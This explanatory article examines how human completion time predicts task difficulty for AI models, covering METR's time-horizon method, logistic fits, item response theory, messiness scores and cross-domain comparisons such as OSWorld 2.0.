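# What makes a task hard for AI models besides human completion time: domain, obscurity, type of reasoning and reading load

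## How human time is used to measure task difficulty for a model

Evaluators of artificial intelligence often estimate how difficult a task is for a language model from human completion time, which is the time a person with the relevant skills takes to finish the task successfully. Difficulty here means how likely a given model is to fail the task over repeated attempts. Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text or code. Evaluators usually run the model as an agent, with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a model's success rate on a task is the share of its attempts that pass.

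Human completion time tracks difficulty for models well across a wide range of task lengths, but it can be badly wrong about a particular pair of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports how models and outside contractors did on real issues from an internal code repository. One contractor needed 69 minutes for a slight variant of issue 9-2. Another needed 93 minutes for issue 11, which called for simple comments in ten Python files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, fixed issue 9-2 in all five of its attempts but failed issue 11 in all eleven. Two other models failed issue 11 in another twenty attempts. The 24-minute difference in human time is far too small to explain these results.

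Later models show the same unevenness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, never succeeds at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If difficulty depended only on length, the agent would pass each of these tasks roughly half the time. Something besides length therefore affects difficulty, and measuring it first requires knowing exactly what human time predicts.

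### Timing people

METR, a research non-profit, developed the best-known method for turning human time into a measure of AI capability. It uses a suite of tasks that software can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A mid-length task takes 56 minutes and involves working out conversion rules from examples, then writing a script that uses them to convert data from one format to another. One of the long tasks takes 8 hours and requires a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. METR counts work as a single long task only if it forms a coherent whole, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

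The suite had 170 tasks in the original study and grew to 228 in January 2026. In METR's next update, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). That update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

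METR measures how long each task takes by paying people, called baseliners, to attempt it under timed conditions. They are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and earn bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other baseliners. They start out unfamiliar with each project, as a new contractor would. The repository's own maintainers, who already know the code, needed about five minutes for each of the two issues above.

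METR measures human completion time using only successful attempts, which in the original study were 286 of the 558 attempts on tasks longer than a minute. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures partly because estimating how success depends on time for every task would have taken far more attempts than was practical. They also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some baseliners lacked the expertise, and some gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. The pay scheme also rewarded people for abandoning a hard task and moving to an easier one. Excluding failures makes the recorded times too short if slow people tend not to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the failed attempts back into the analysis, which raised METR's headline figures for models by 28–47%.

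The successful times for a task are then combined into a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the n times multiplied together. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 2 hours, the geometric mean is 1 hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. The geometric mean suits data in which taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted model performance better than the ordinary average did. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

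Many tasks have no successful human attempt to time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead, most often for long tasks. When releasing its January suite, METR (2026) acknowledged that only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more had measured human times. The measured times are noisy too. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. So a task rated at one hour may well take twenty minutes or three hours.

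### From success rates to a time horizon

METR runs each agent on each task about eight times (its current procedure uses six) and marks every run as a pass or a fail. Where a task gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. In the form with base-2 logarithms the equation is

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

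where

- p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at the task;
- t is the task's human completion time;
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks at which the curve predicts success half the time;
- β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer;
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

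The time t comes from the baseliners, while h and β are fitted to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. Each task in a large family of similar ones counts for less, so that a dozen variations on one puzzle do not dominate the result.

The expression inside σ is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and positive values mean better than even. Since log₂ t goes up by 1 whenever t doubles, β is the amount by which the log-odds fall with each doubling of human completion time. For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the predictions are these:

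| Human completion time | Doublings from the horizon | Log-odds | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 below | 2.4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 below | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 above | −1.2 | 23% |

The model's chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer. Its log-odds of success are 2.4 lower on a task sixteen times as long as another, enough to make a probable success a probable failure, though neither would be close to certain. The 93-minute repository issue is 0.43 of a doubling longer than the 69-minute one, so a model that passed the shorter issue half the time should have passed the longer one about 44% of the time.

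A slope of 0.6 is realistic for the models in the original study. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which a model should succeed four times in five, were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. Success at 80% corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, so the 80% horizon lies 1.39/β doublings below h. If β is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of 5, which is within the range they found. The model in the table would then have an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes.

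The slope varies between models, though, and is less certain than it looks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which implies a slope nearer 0.4. The slope is this low partly because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter. In its March note, METR tested this by editing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. In the same note, METR compared how well several kinds of curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best.

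The horizon is measured in the time tasks take people, not the time an agent spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon in its opening summary as the longest task a model can complete. The model in the table, for example, would be expected to pass nearly a quarter of its attempts at 16-hour tasks.

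### Residual difficulty

Residual difficulty is the part of a task's difficulty that human completion time misses. It is measured as the gap between a model's observed success rate on the task and the rate the curve predicts from human time. Suppose the model in the table succeeds at a particular one-hour task only 40% of the time, when the curve predicted 77%. In log-odds, the observed rate is −0.4 and the predicted rate is 1.2, so the shortfall is about 1.6. Each doubling of human time is worth 0.6 in log-odds, so the shortfall equals about 2.7 doublings. Doubling one hour 2.7 times gives about 6.4 hours, so this one-hour task is about as hard for the model as an average 6.4-hour task.

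This conversion into equivalent human time makes very different obstacles comparable, but the result depends on the slope. With the same 4-hour horizon and 40% success rate, the task would be equivalent to 5.3 hours at a slope of 1 and about 8 hours at a slope of 0.4. The result also depends on the number of runs. With eight runs and a true success rate near 40%, chance typically shifts it by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) in either direction.

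Errors in the human times look exactly like residual difficulty. If the one-hour rating rests on a single baseliner who happened to be quick, the task may usually take longer than an hour. An error of a factor of 3, which is within the usual range for one attempt, equals 1.6 doublings. A residual of 2.7 doublings is harder to explain by timing error, though one task timed once would still be weak evidence of extra difficulty.

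The conversion also fails when a model passes all or none of its runs at a task, because its log-odds are then plus or minus infinity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that this happened in 83% of cases. If the standard curve were right and the runs independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Evaluators therefore have to pool results over many tasks or many models before they can express a residual in hours. Kwa and colleagues used a cruder measure, the excess success rate, which stays finite when a model never succeeds. It is observed success minus predicted success, divided by predicted success, and is −48% for the one-hour task above.

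A model can also do better than the curve predicts. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and gave a vaguer description of what to look for. Baseliners took 53 minutes, up from 24. At a slope of 0.6, the extra time should have cut the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, from 34% to about 21%. Instead, it rose to 50%. The change made the task slower for people but easier for the model, which no adjustment to the curve could have predicted. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 would often search for that exact phrase, find nothing because the document called itself the "ARA report", and guess. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly.

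### Learning difficulty from the models' own results

Item response theory, a statistical method used in standardised testing of students, can measure task difficulty without timing anybody. It estimates task difficulty and solver ability together from a table of successes and failures. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each task has one number for difficulty, each solver has one number for ability, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. The fitting procedure adjusts these numbers until they reproduce the table as closely as possible, which gives a high difficulty to a task that nearly every model fails and a high ability to a model that passes tasks most others fail.

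METR's equation has the same form as the one used in item response theory. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of its human completion time, and estimates only the model's parameters. Measured by human time, issue 11 was barely harder than issue 9-2. Item response theory would have given it a much higher difficulty because the models kept failing it.

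Difficulty learned from models' results has an obvious advantage for predicting which of these tasks a model will pass, but it requires results from models before it can rate a task. Adding models to the table can also change another model's ability score. The scores have no natural unit, since the whole scale can be stretched or shifted without changing any prediction. So someone deciding whether to hand a piece of work to an agent can interpret "about a day's work for an engineer", but not a difficulty of 1.7.

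That is the main reason evaluators want a human scale. Kwa and colleagues also wanted a common yardstick across benchmarks, which models tend to saturate within a few years. Human time let them place GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, with one of 110 minutes, on the same scale, and forecasters have since extrapolated the trend. In education, the Lexile Framework similarly ties an abstract reading ability score to something familiar. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, instead uses item response theory with no outside anchor. This lets it combine many benchmarks that have no human times, but makes it harder to interpret.

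Nguyen and Fithian combine the two approaches by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and, in the same fit, relating those difficulties to human time. Their statistical model splits a task's difficulty into a part predicted by human time, a part shared by similar tasks, and a remainder specific to the task. The last two parts make up the residual difficulty, and this estimate is more useful than the one-model calculation above because it uses results from every model that attempted the task.

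How baseliners spend their time helps explain some of the variation in model success that human completion time doesn't account for. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding on a network. A model that already knows the facts saves much of that time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took a large share of the total. On the repository issues, the contractors often didn't know the tools in use, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger body of code around the problem.

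Four factors could make tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty for a model. Domain is the task's field and medium, such as software, mathematics, law or operating a computer by mouse. Obscurity is how rarely the task, its facts or its format appear in the model's training data. Type of reasoning is whether a solution needs recall, long calculation, search or a new idea. Reading load is how much text, code or other material the solver must take in.

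## How much of the difficulty human time explains

Human completion time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in how often models succeed on METR's software tasks. But those tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and the relationship is much weaker among tasks of similar length. Domain, obscurity, type of reasoning and reading load can improve a prediction only by explaining variation that human time doesn't.

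### Why longer tasks should be harder

The usual explanation for why AI models fail more often on tasks that take people longer is that these tasks have more steps, and failing any one step fails the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made this precise by assuming that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length. An agent with a half-life of one hour would pass half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks.

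If an agent's risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured it at between a sixth and a quarter, so success falls off more gradually than a constant risk implies. Ord has since concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve isn't enough to support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length may differ in risk. Even if each task has its own constant risk, the average over many tasks can follow METR's logistic curve exactly, as long as the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. The curve flattens because agents fail some short, high-risk tasks and complete some long, low-risk ones.

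Repeated runs are a stricter test of whether the risk of failure per minute is constant. If it is, a model is as likely to pass a task four times in a row as to pass, once, a task four times as long with the same risk per minute. The horizon for four straight successes should then be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon, provided that the mix of risky and safe tasks is the same at every length. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría (2026) found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on METR's data. Runs of the same task agree with each other more than they would under a constant risk. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether the model can do that particular task at all, and less on how many chances it had to make a mistake.

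Longer tasks generally have more steps across METR's full range of tasks, where the shortest are single decisions by design and the eight-hour ones are machine learning research problems. But human time can also correlate with difficulty for other reasons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and found an especially strong relationship between human time and difficulty for models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. METR suspected that the hard problems there were harder in ways other than being longer.

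Any step in a task can fail, but agents can often recover. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task or submitting an answer too early.

The risk of error at each step also depends on the size of the whole task. Zhao gave two open reasoning models a task whose steps could be checked individually, then doubled the number of steps. In all four experiments, average accuracy on the same opening steps was lower in the longer task. The longer task also had longer lists for the models to look things up in, and these appeared to cause the largest part of the drop. Some of what looks like accumulated risk may therefore come from having more to read.

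Success falls with task length for several reasons, and we can't distinguish them by the curve's shape. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical puzzles, compared METR's logistic curve with an exponential decay like Ord's. The two curves gave very similar model rankings and similar horizons. A good fit is evidence that human time is useful for prediction, but not that the step-by-step explanation is right.

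### The fit on METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and regressed it on the logarithm of human time. They report an R² (the share of the variation the fitted line explains) of 0.83 in a figure and about 0.80 in the text. They also write that other factors "substantially influence the difficulty of tasks".

If a task is harder or easier for one model than its length predicts, it tends to be so for other models too. Success rates on individual tasks have an average correlation of about 0.7 between pairs of models. After adjusting for task length and each model's horizon, the correlation is still 0.38, though it would be near zero if the remaining differences were luck. Either the tasks have something else in common that affects how well models do, or some of the human times are wrong, which would throw off the prediction for every model.

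The fit would be looser for a single model, because averaging removes much of the noise. For example, Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, compared how long people took over content moderation decisions with how much reasoning text models produced before making the same decisions. The correlation was 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 for averages over groups of similar decisions. The study measured effort rather than success, but averaging strengthens a correlation in the same way for both.

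The mix of tasks also improves the fit. METR combined single-step questions that take people under a minute, longer software tasks, and seven research problems rated at eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed essentially all of the first set, 58% of the second and 4% of the third. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success between the tasks under a minute and the rest. These tasks also differ in format, since many of the shortest are multiple-choice questions while the longer ones require an agent to work with files and tools, but in the regression the whole contrast counts as an effect of time.

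Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated task difficulty from models' results and then compared it with human time. They used a form of item response theory that also gives each task a second number, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Their data covered passes and failures on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

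The 0.81 from Liu and colleagues is based on the same tasks and the same human times as METR's 0.83, so the two figures are not separate confirmations of the link between difficulty and human time. Liu and colleagues describe their work as independent validation of METR's findings, which is too strong for this link. Their study does add evidence that the link doesn't depend on METR's way of fitting it.

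Tasks from elsewhere test the conversion better. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that annotators had sorted into four time brackets, Liu and colleagues' predicted times rose from bracket to bracket, as they should. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions, they compared their predictions with the times at which people first solved each challenge. They left out the challenges that no model solved, because models' results give little information about how hard those are. R² was only 0.45, yet 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the true time.

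### Why a high R² can hide large errors

R² compares the scatter around a line with the total spread of the data, so it depends on which tasks are in the sample. If the tasks are similar in length, even small errors produce a low R², which is probably what happened on Cybench. The tasks in METR's suite vary so much in length that R² can be high even when the errors are large.

Suppose the total variance in success rates is 1, with 0.83 due to human time and 0.17 due to everything else. In a sample where the logarithms of the task times are spread only a third as widely and the scatter around the line stays the same, the part due to time falls to a ninth of 0.83, or about 0.09, because variance goes with the square of the spread. R² is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.17), or about 0.35. It is lower because the task times vary less, even though the relationship between human time and success is unchanged.

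If METR's tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the same calculation would give these values for narrower ranges:

| Range of human completion times | Share of the full logarithmic range | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | All | 0.83 |
| 10 minutes to 8 hours | One third | 0.35 |
| 1 hour to 4 hours | One eighth | 0.07 |

The last row matters in practice because the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025). Within such a range, human time does very little to predict which tasks a model will pass, and the other factors mostly determine the result.

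If task lengths are spread evenly over METR's range, an R² of 0.81 between difficulty and log time leaves a typical error of about a factor of four in task length. A task predicted to take one hour, based on its difficulty for models, could easily take a person 15 minutes or 4 hours. That is precise enough to tell a one-minute task from a one-day task, but not to rank tasks of similar length.

Nguyen and Fithian related human time to difficulty in METR's data with a curve that could bend where needed, instead of a straight line. The curve rose steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that band still differed in difficulty, but human time did little to predict which were harder. In their analysis, getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

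A wide range of task lengths suits METR's main purpose, measuring how fast horizons grow. In its January note, METR explained that errors in the human times hardly affect the estimated growth rate when task lengths differ by a factor of thousands. The wide range doesn't reduce the effect of those errors when a user compares two tasks that each take a person an afternoon.

### Errors in the human times

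Some of the scatter comes from random errors in the recorded human times. These errors weaken the measured relationship between time and success, so the true R² on METR's tasks is probably somewhat above 0.83. The same errors would weaken it far more over a narrower range of task lengths, because they would make up a larger share of the differences between recorded times.

Estimated times are a bigger concern than noisy ones. Researchers estimated 21 of the 169 task times in the original study, and Nguyen and Fithian report that experts set 29% of the times in the 228-task suite. Estimates can be badly off. When Kwa and colleagues had baseliners attempt four SWE-bench Verified issues that annotators had rated as fixes of under 15 minutes, the attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code, which explains some of the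 gap but also shows how much a task's time depends on who is doing it.

These errors would be more harmful if they all went in one direction. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so the suite may consistently overstate or understate their length. Such a bias could leave R² high while distorting the relationship between human time and difficulty at the long end, where the strongest models now are.

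### Where the relationship weakens or fails

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 paid freelance programming jobs. METR reports no significant relationship between a job's price and o1's success on it. This surprised METR because longer tasks are clearly harder on similar software benchmarks. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's note on limitations that price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and that the result was still unexplained.

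The SWE-Lancer result is stronger evidence against price as a predictor of difficulty than against human time. Nobody timed people on the jobs, and a client may pay more because a job is urgent or the budget is generous. Video length was also a poor proxy for the time needed to answer questions about a video. Testing whether human time itself fails as a predictor on SWE-Lancer would require timing engineers on a sample of the jobs and checking whether those times predict model success better than the prices do.

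On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, METR found that questions that take people longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored poorly, but only slightly harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored well. The link between human time and success weakened as models approached the top of the benchmark. METR sets aside results where the slope relating task length to failure is below 0.25, because doubling the length of a task then multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At the slope of 0.6 typical of METR's own task suite, doubling the length multiplies those odds by 1.82.

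Human time may matter less for strong models on questions like these, but other explanations are possible. The benchmark has few questions and they cover a narrow range of times, which would weaken the fit for any model. A model near the top also fails few questions, and some of those may have wrong answer keys, which are unrelated to human time. METR proposed a further analysis to check for such errors. The slope stayed about the same across ability levels on METR's own tasks and on LiveCodeBench, so the relationship does not weaken for stronger models on every benchmark.

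Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found human time to be a weak predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks outside software. METR's R² therefore describes only one collection of software tasks. Differences between fields may be large enough that the relationship no longer holds when many kinds of work are pooled.

### Messy tasks

METR also tried to explain what length leaves over. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that agents struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to go looking for information. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function when each query to it was costly. They drew up a list of 16 properties that might make real work harder than benchmark tasks, including:

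- a limited resource that can't be replenished;
- a good chance of making an irreversible mistake;
- an environment that changes while the agent works;
- no means of checking an answer before submitting it;
- an unusual constraint that makes the task less routine.

Two contractors and a researcher marked each of the 16 properties as present or absent in METR's longer tasks, and the number present was the task's messiness score. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

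They then compared these scores with the excess success rate, here the observed rate minus the rate predicted from task length. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a drop of about 8.1 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, that is equivalent to making a task at a model's 50% horizon about one and a half times as long. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251), which is substantial for a simple count.

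The estimate probably exaggerates the effect. Kwa and colleagues chose properties they expected to make tasks harder and that seemed relevant to the models of the time, so they warn that the list is partly selected against those models. The correction may work less well for models released much earlier or later. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks were messy, which makes it harder to separate the effects of messiness and length. A single total also can't show which properties matter, since it counts a novel problem and a changing environment equally.

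Messiness did not slow progress, however. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks that take humans under an hour into a messier and a tidier half, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both between January 2023 and May 2025, though models did worse on the messier half throughout. A factor can therefore strongly affect whether a model passes a task today but have little effect on how fast models improve. The tasks in the study were fairly tidy, so this result may not extend to work as messy as a research paper.

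### Whether difficulty has a single unit

Some critics doubt that any single scale could measure difficulty, however well evaluators measure human time. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025), an essay on METR's method, argues that hours can't measure every kind of difficulty because the different kinds have no common unit. In its example, Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to conclude that Amundsen's feat was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand is difficult because of the physical work, factoring an enormous number because of the computation, and ending a war because of the people involved.

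Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises a related objection to measures of how much models have improved. Describing progress as fast or slow requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which every unit is the same size. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Statistical indices have the same problem, because the size of their units depends on statistical assumptions. So does the difficulty scale of Liu and colleagues, since converting its units into hours makes them easier to understand but doesn't make them equal. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones and comparing samples of models' work side by side instead of reducing progress to one number.

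The main reply is that a measure can predict well without capturing what difficulty is. The essay on horizons concedes this, citing Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract visual puzzles that correlates with other things people care about. A commenter on the essay compared METR's trend to scaling laws, the regular relationships between the size of a model's training and its error in predicting text. That error tracks many useful abilities, though no basic theory explains why.

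The evidence supports the reply for the kind of software work METR tests, where one number per task predicts fairly well which models will pass. It gives little support for comparing a software task with a negotiation or a scientific discovery, since nobody has shown that human time puts those on the same scale. Lewis's objection applies even within software. METR's scale counts a doubling from 3 to 6 minutes the same as a doubling from 3 to 6 hours, but in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis the shorter doubling adds almost nothing to a task's difficulty, while the longer one adds a good deal.

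## Domain: why equal human time does not mean equal difficulty across fields

Tasks that take people the same amount of time are much harder for models in some fields than in others. In 2025, the best models could pass about half of the software tasks that take a person 100 minutes. On tasks that involve operating a computer by mouse, they could pass half only of those that take a person about two minutes. Newer models can complete much longer tasks in both domains at the same success rate, but the gap was probably about as wide in June 2026.

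A domain has three parts that could each make a task harder. Its subject matter is the knowledge the task needs, such as tax law or chemistry. Its medium is how the model receives information and acts, which may be through text, images, a mouse and screen, or a machine in the physical world. Its method of checking is how someone decides whether the result is right, perhaps by running tests, comparing it with a known answer or asking an expert.

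These parts of a domain usually change together. A programming problem comes as text, and tests can show within seconds whether the code works. A travel booking comes as pictures of a web page, and an agent that picks the wrong date may get no sign of the mistake. If a model does better at the programming, we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences is responsible.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

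In July 2025, METR extended its method beyond its own suite by estimating horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. It chose benchmarks with public results for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

Separate scores for a benchmark's easy, medium and hard tasks are enough to fit both a horizon and a slope. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which can't determine both. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

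A simplified calculation for OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks in ordinary desktop programs, illustrates this. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best agent scored 42.5%. Because times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail, METR divided the human times by people's success rate, which turns 112 seconds into about 2.6 minutes. The agent's success rate of 42.5% means log-odds of −0.3, so at a slope of 0.6 the tasks are half a doubling longer than its horizon. If every task took 2.6 minutes, the horizon would be about 1.8 minutes.

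METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, competition mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Self-driving improved much more slowly. Using a separate method, METR estimated a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's driving software, compared with about 3 months for mock versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. METR wrote in its January note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

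Some of the gap in horizons between domains may come from the people used for comparison. METR had no timings for individual AIME questions, so Thomas Kwa estimated them from the exam's three-hour limit, assuming a student who would get about 10 of the 15 questions right. Top students work faster, so comparing models with them would have given shorter horizons. A domain can also have a short horizon partly because people are unusually quick at it. On OSWorld, for example, almost any computer user has had years of practice at clicking through menus.

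The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. On a log scale, most of the distance from a two-minute horizon to a 100-minute one lies between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises over that range on METR's software tasks. If computer use is similar, the fiftyfold gap of 2025 reflected a smaller difference in ability than it appears to.

### Newer results outside computer use

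The software horizons in that comparison are now far out of date. In March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (reported by The Decoder). METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR added longer tasks in November, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

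The horizons for cybersecurity and science are harder to update. METR's headline horizon pools cybersecurity with software engineering and machine learning, so it can't show whether models are ahead or behind in any of the three. The 2025 horizon for science came from GPQA Diamond, which is too easy to give a reliable horizon for the strongest models. A new horizon for science would need questions that take people longer and that strong models still often fail.

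The newest evidence on office work compares models with a workplace standard instead of measuring a time horizon. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of its general capabilities index. This shows that a high general ranking isn't enough to do an organisation's routine work acceptably, but it doesn't show that the work was harder than software tasks of the same length.

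### OSWorld 2.0

The most detailed recent evidence on computer use comes from *OSWORLD 2.0*, a June 2026 study by XLANG Lab and collaborators. By then, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the original benchmark. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover employee details from an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

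The agents worked from screenshots and had up to 500 steps per task. They usually made substantial progress but rarely finished everything. Under strict scoring, which counts only completed tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 20.6%, and GPT-5.5 scored 13.0%. With partial credit, based on an average of 27 checks per task, the two models scored 54.8% and 49.5%.

XLANG Lab also compared difficulty for people and for agents. It classed tasks as easy for people if they took under 30 minutes and hard if they took over two hours. For agents, it used the average partial score of five models, counting tasks above 0.7 as easy and those below 0.3 as hard. Of the tasks hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. Of the tasks easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents, while 44.4% each were medium and hard.

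XLANG Lab concludes that its results on computer use don't fit METR's finding that success on software tasks depends mainly on human time. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but some short tasks were hard because they required quick reactions or a visual check of an edited image or video. The researchers therefore expect METR's results to apply only partly to general computer use.

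However, the comparison rests on very few short tasks. The percentages fit a split of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, so the 11.1% is one task out of nine. METR's curve would also predict this result for a model with a short horizon. A model with a horizon of about 20 minutes for computer use should fail about half its attempts at 20-minute tasks, and few tasks in this benchmark would be easy for it.

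The simplified calculation used above for the original OSWorld gives these horizons for the 2026 results:

| Benchmark | Date | Typical human time | Agent's score | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 2025 | 2.6 minutes | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes |
| OSWorld-Verified | June 2026 | 2.6 minutes | 83.5% | 17 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 96 minutes | 20.6% | 20 minutes |

Both 2026 scores are for Claude Opus 4.8, so we can use them to check the assumed slope. The model's log-odds of success are about 3.0 lower on OSWorld 2.0, whose typical task is 5.2 doublings longer. That gives a slope of 0.57 per doubling, close to METR's 0.6. The benchmarks differ in more than length, so the match may be partly luck. It still suggests that success falls about as steeply with human time in computer use as in software, although the time horizon for computer use is much shorter.

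Within OSWorld 2.0, success rates also fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models XLANG Lab plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

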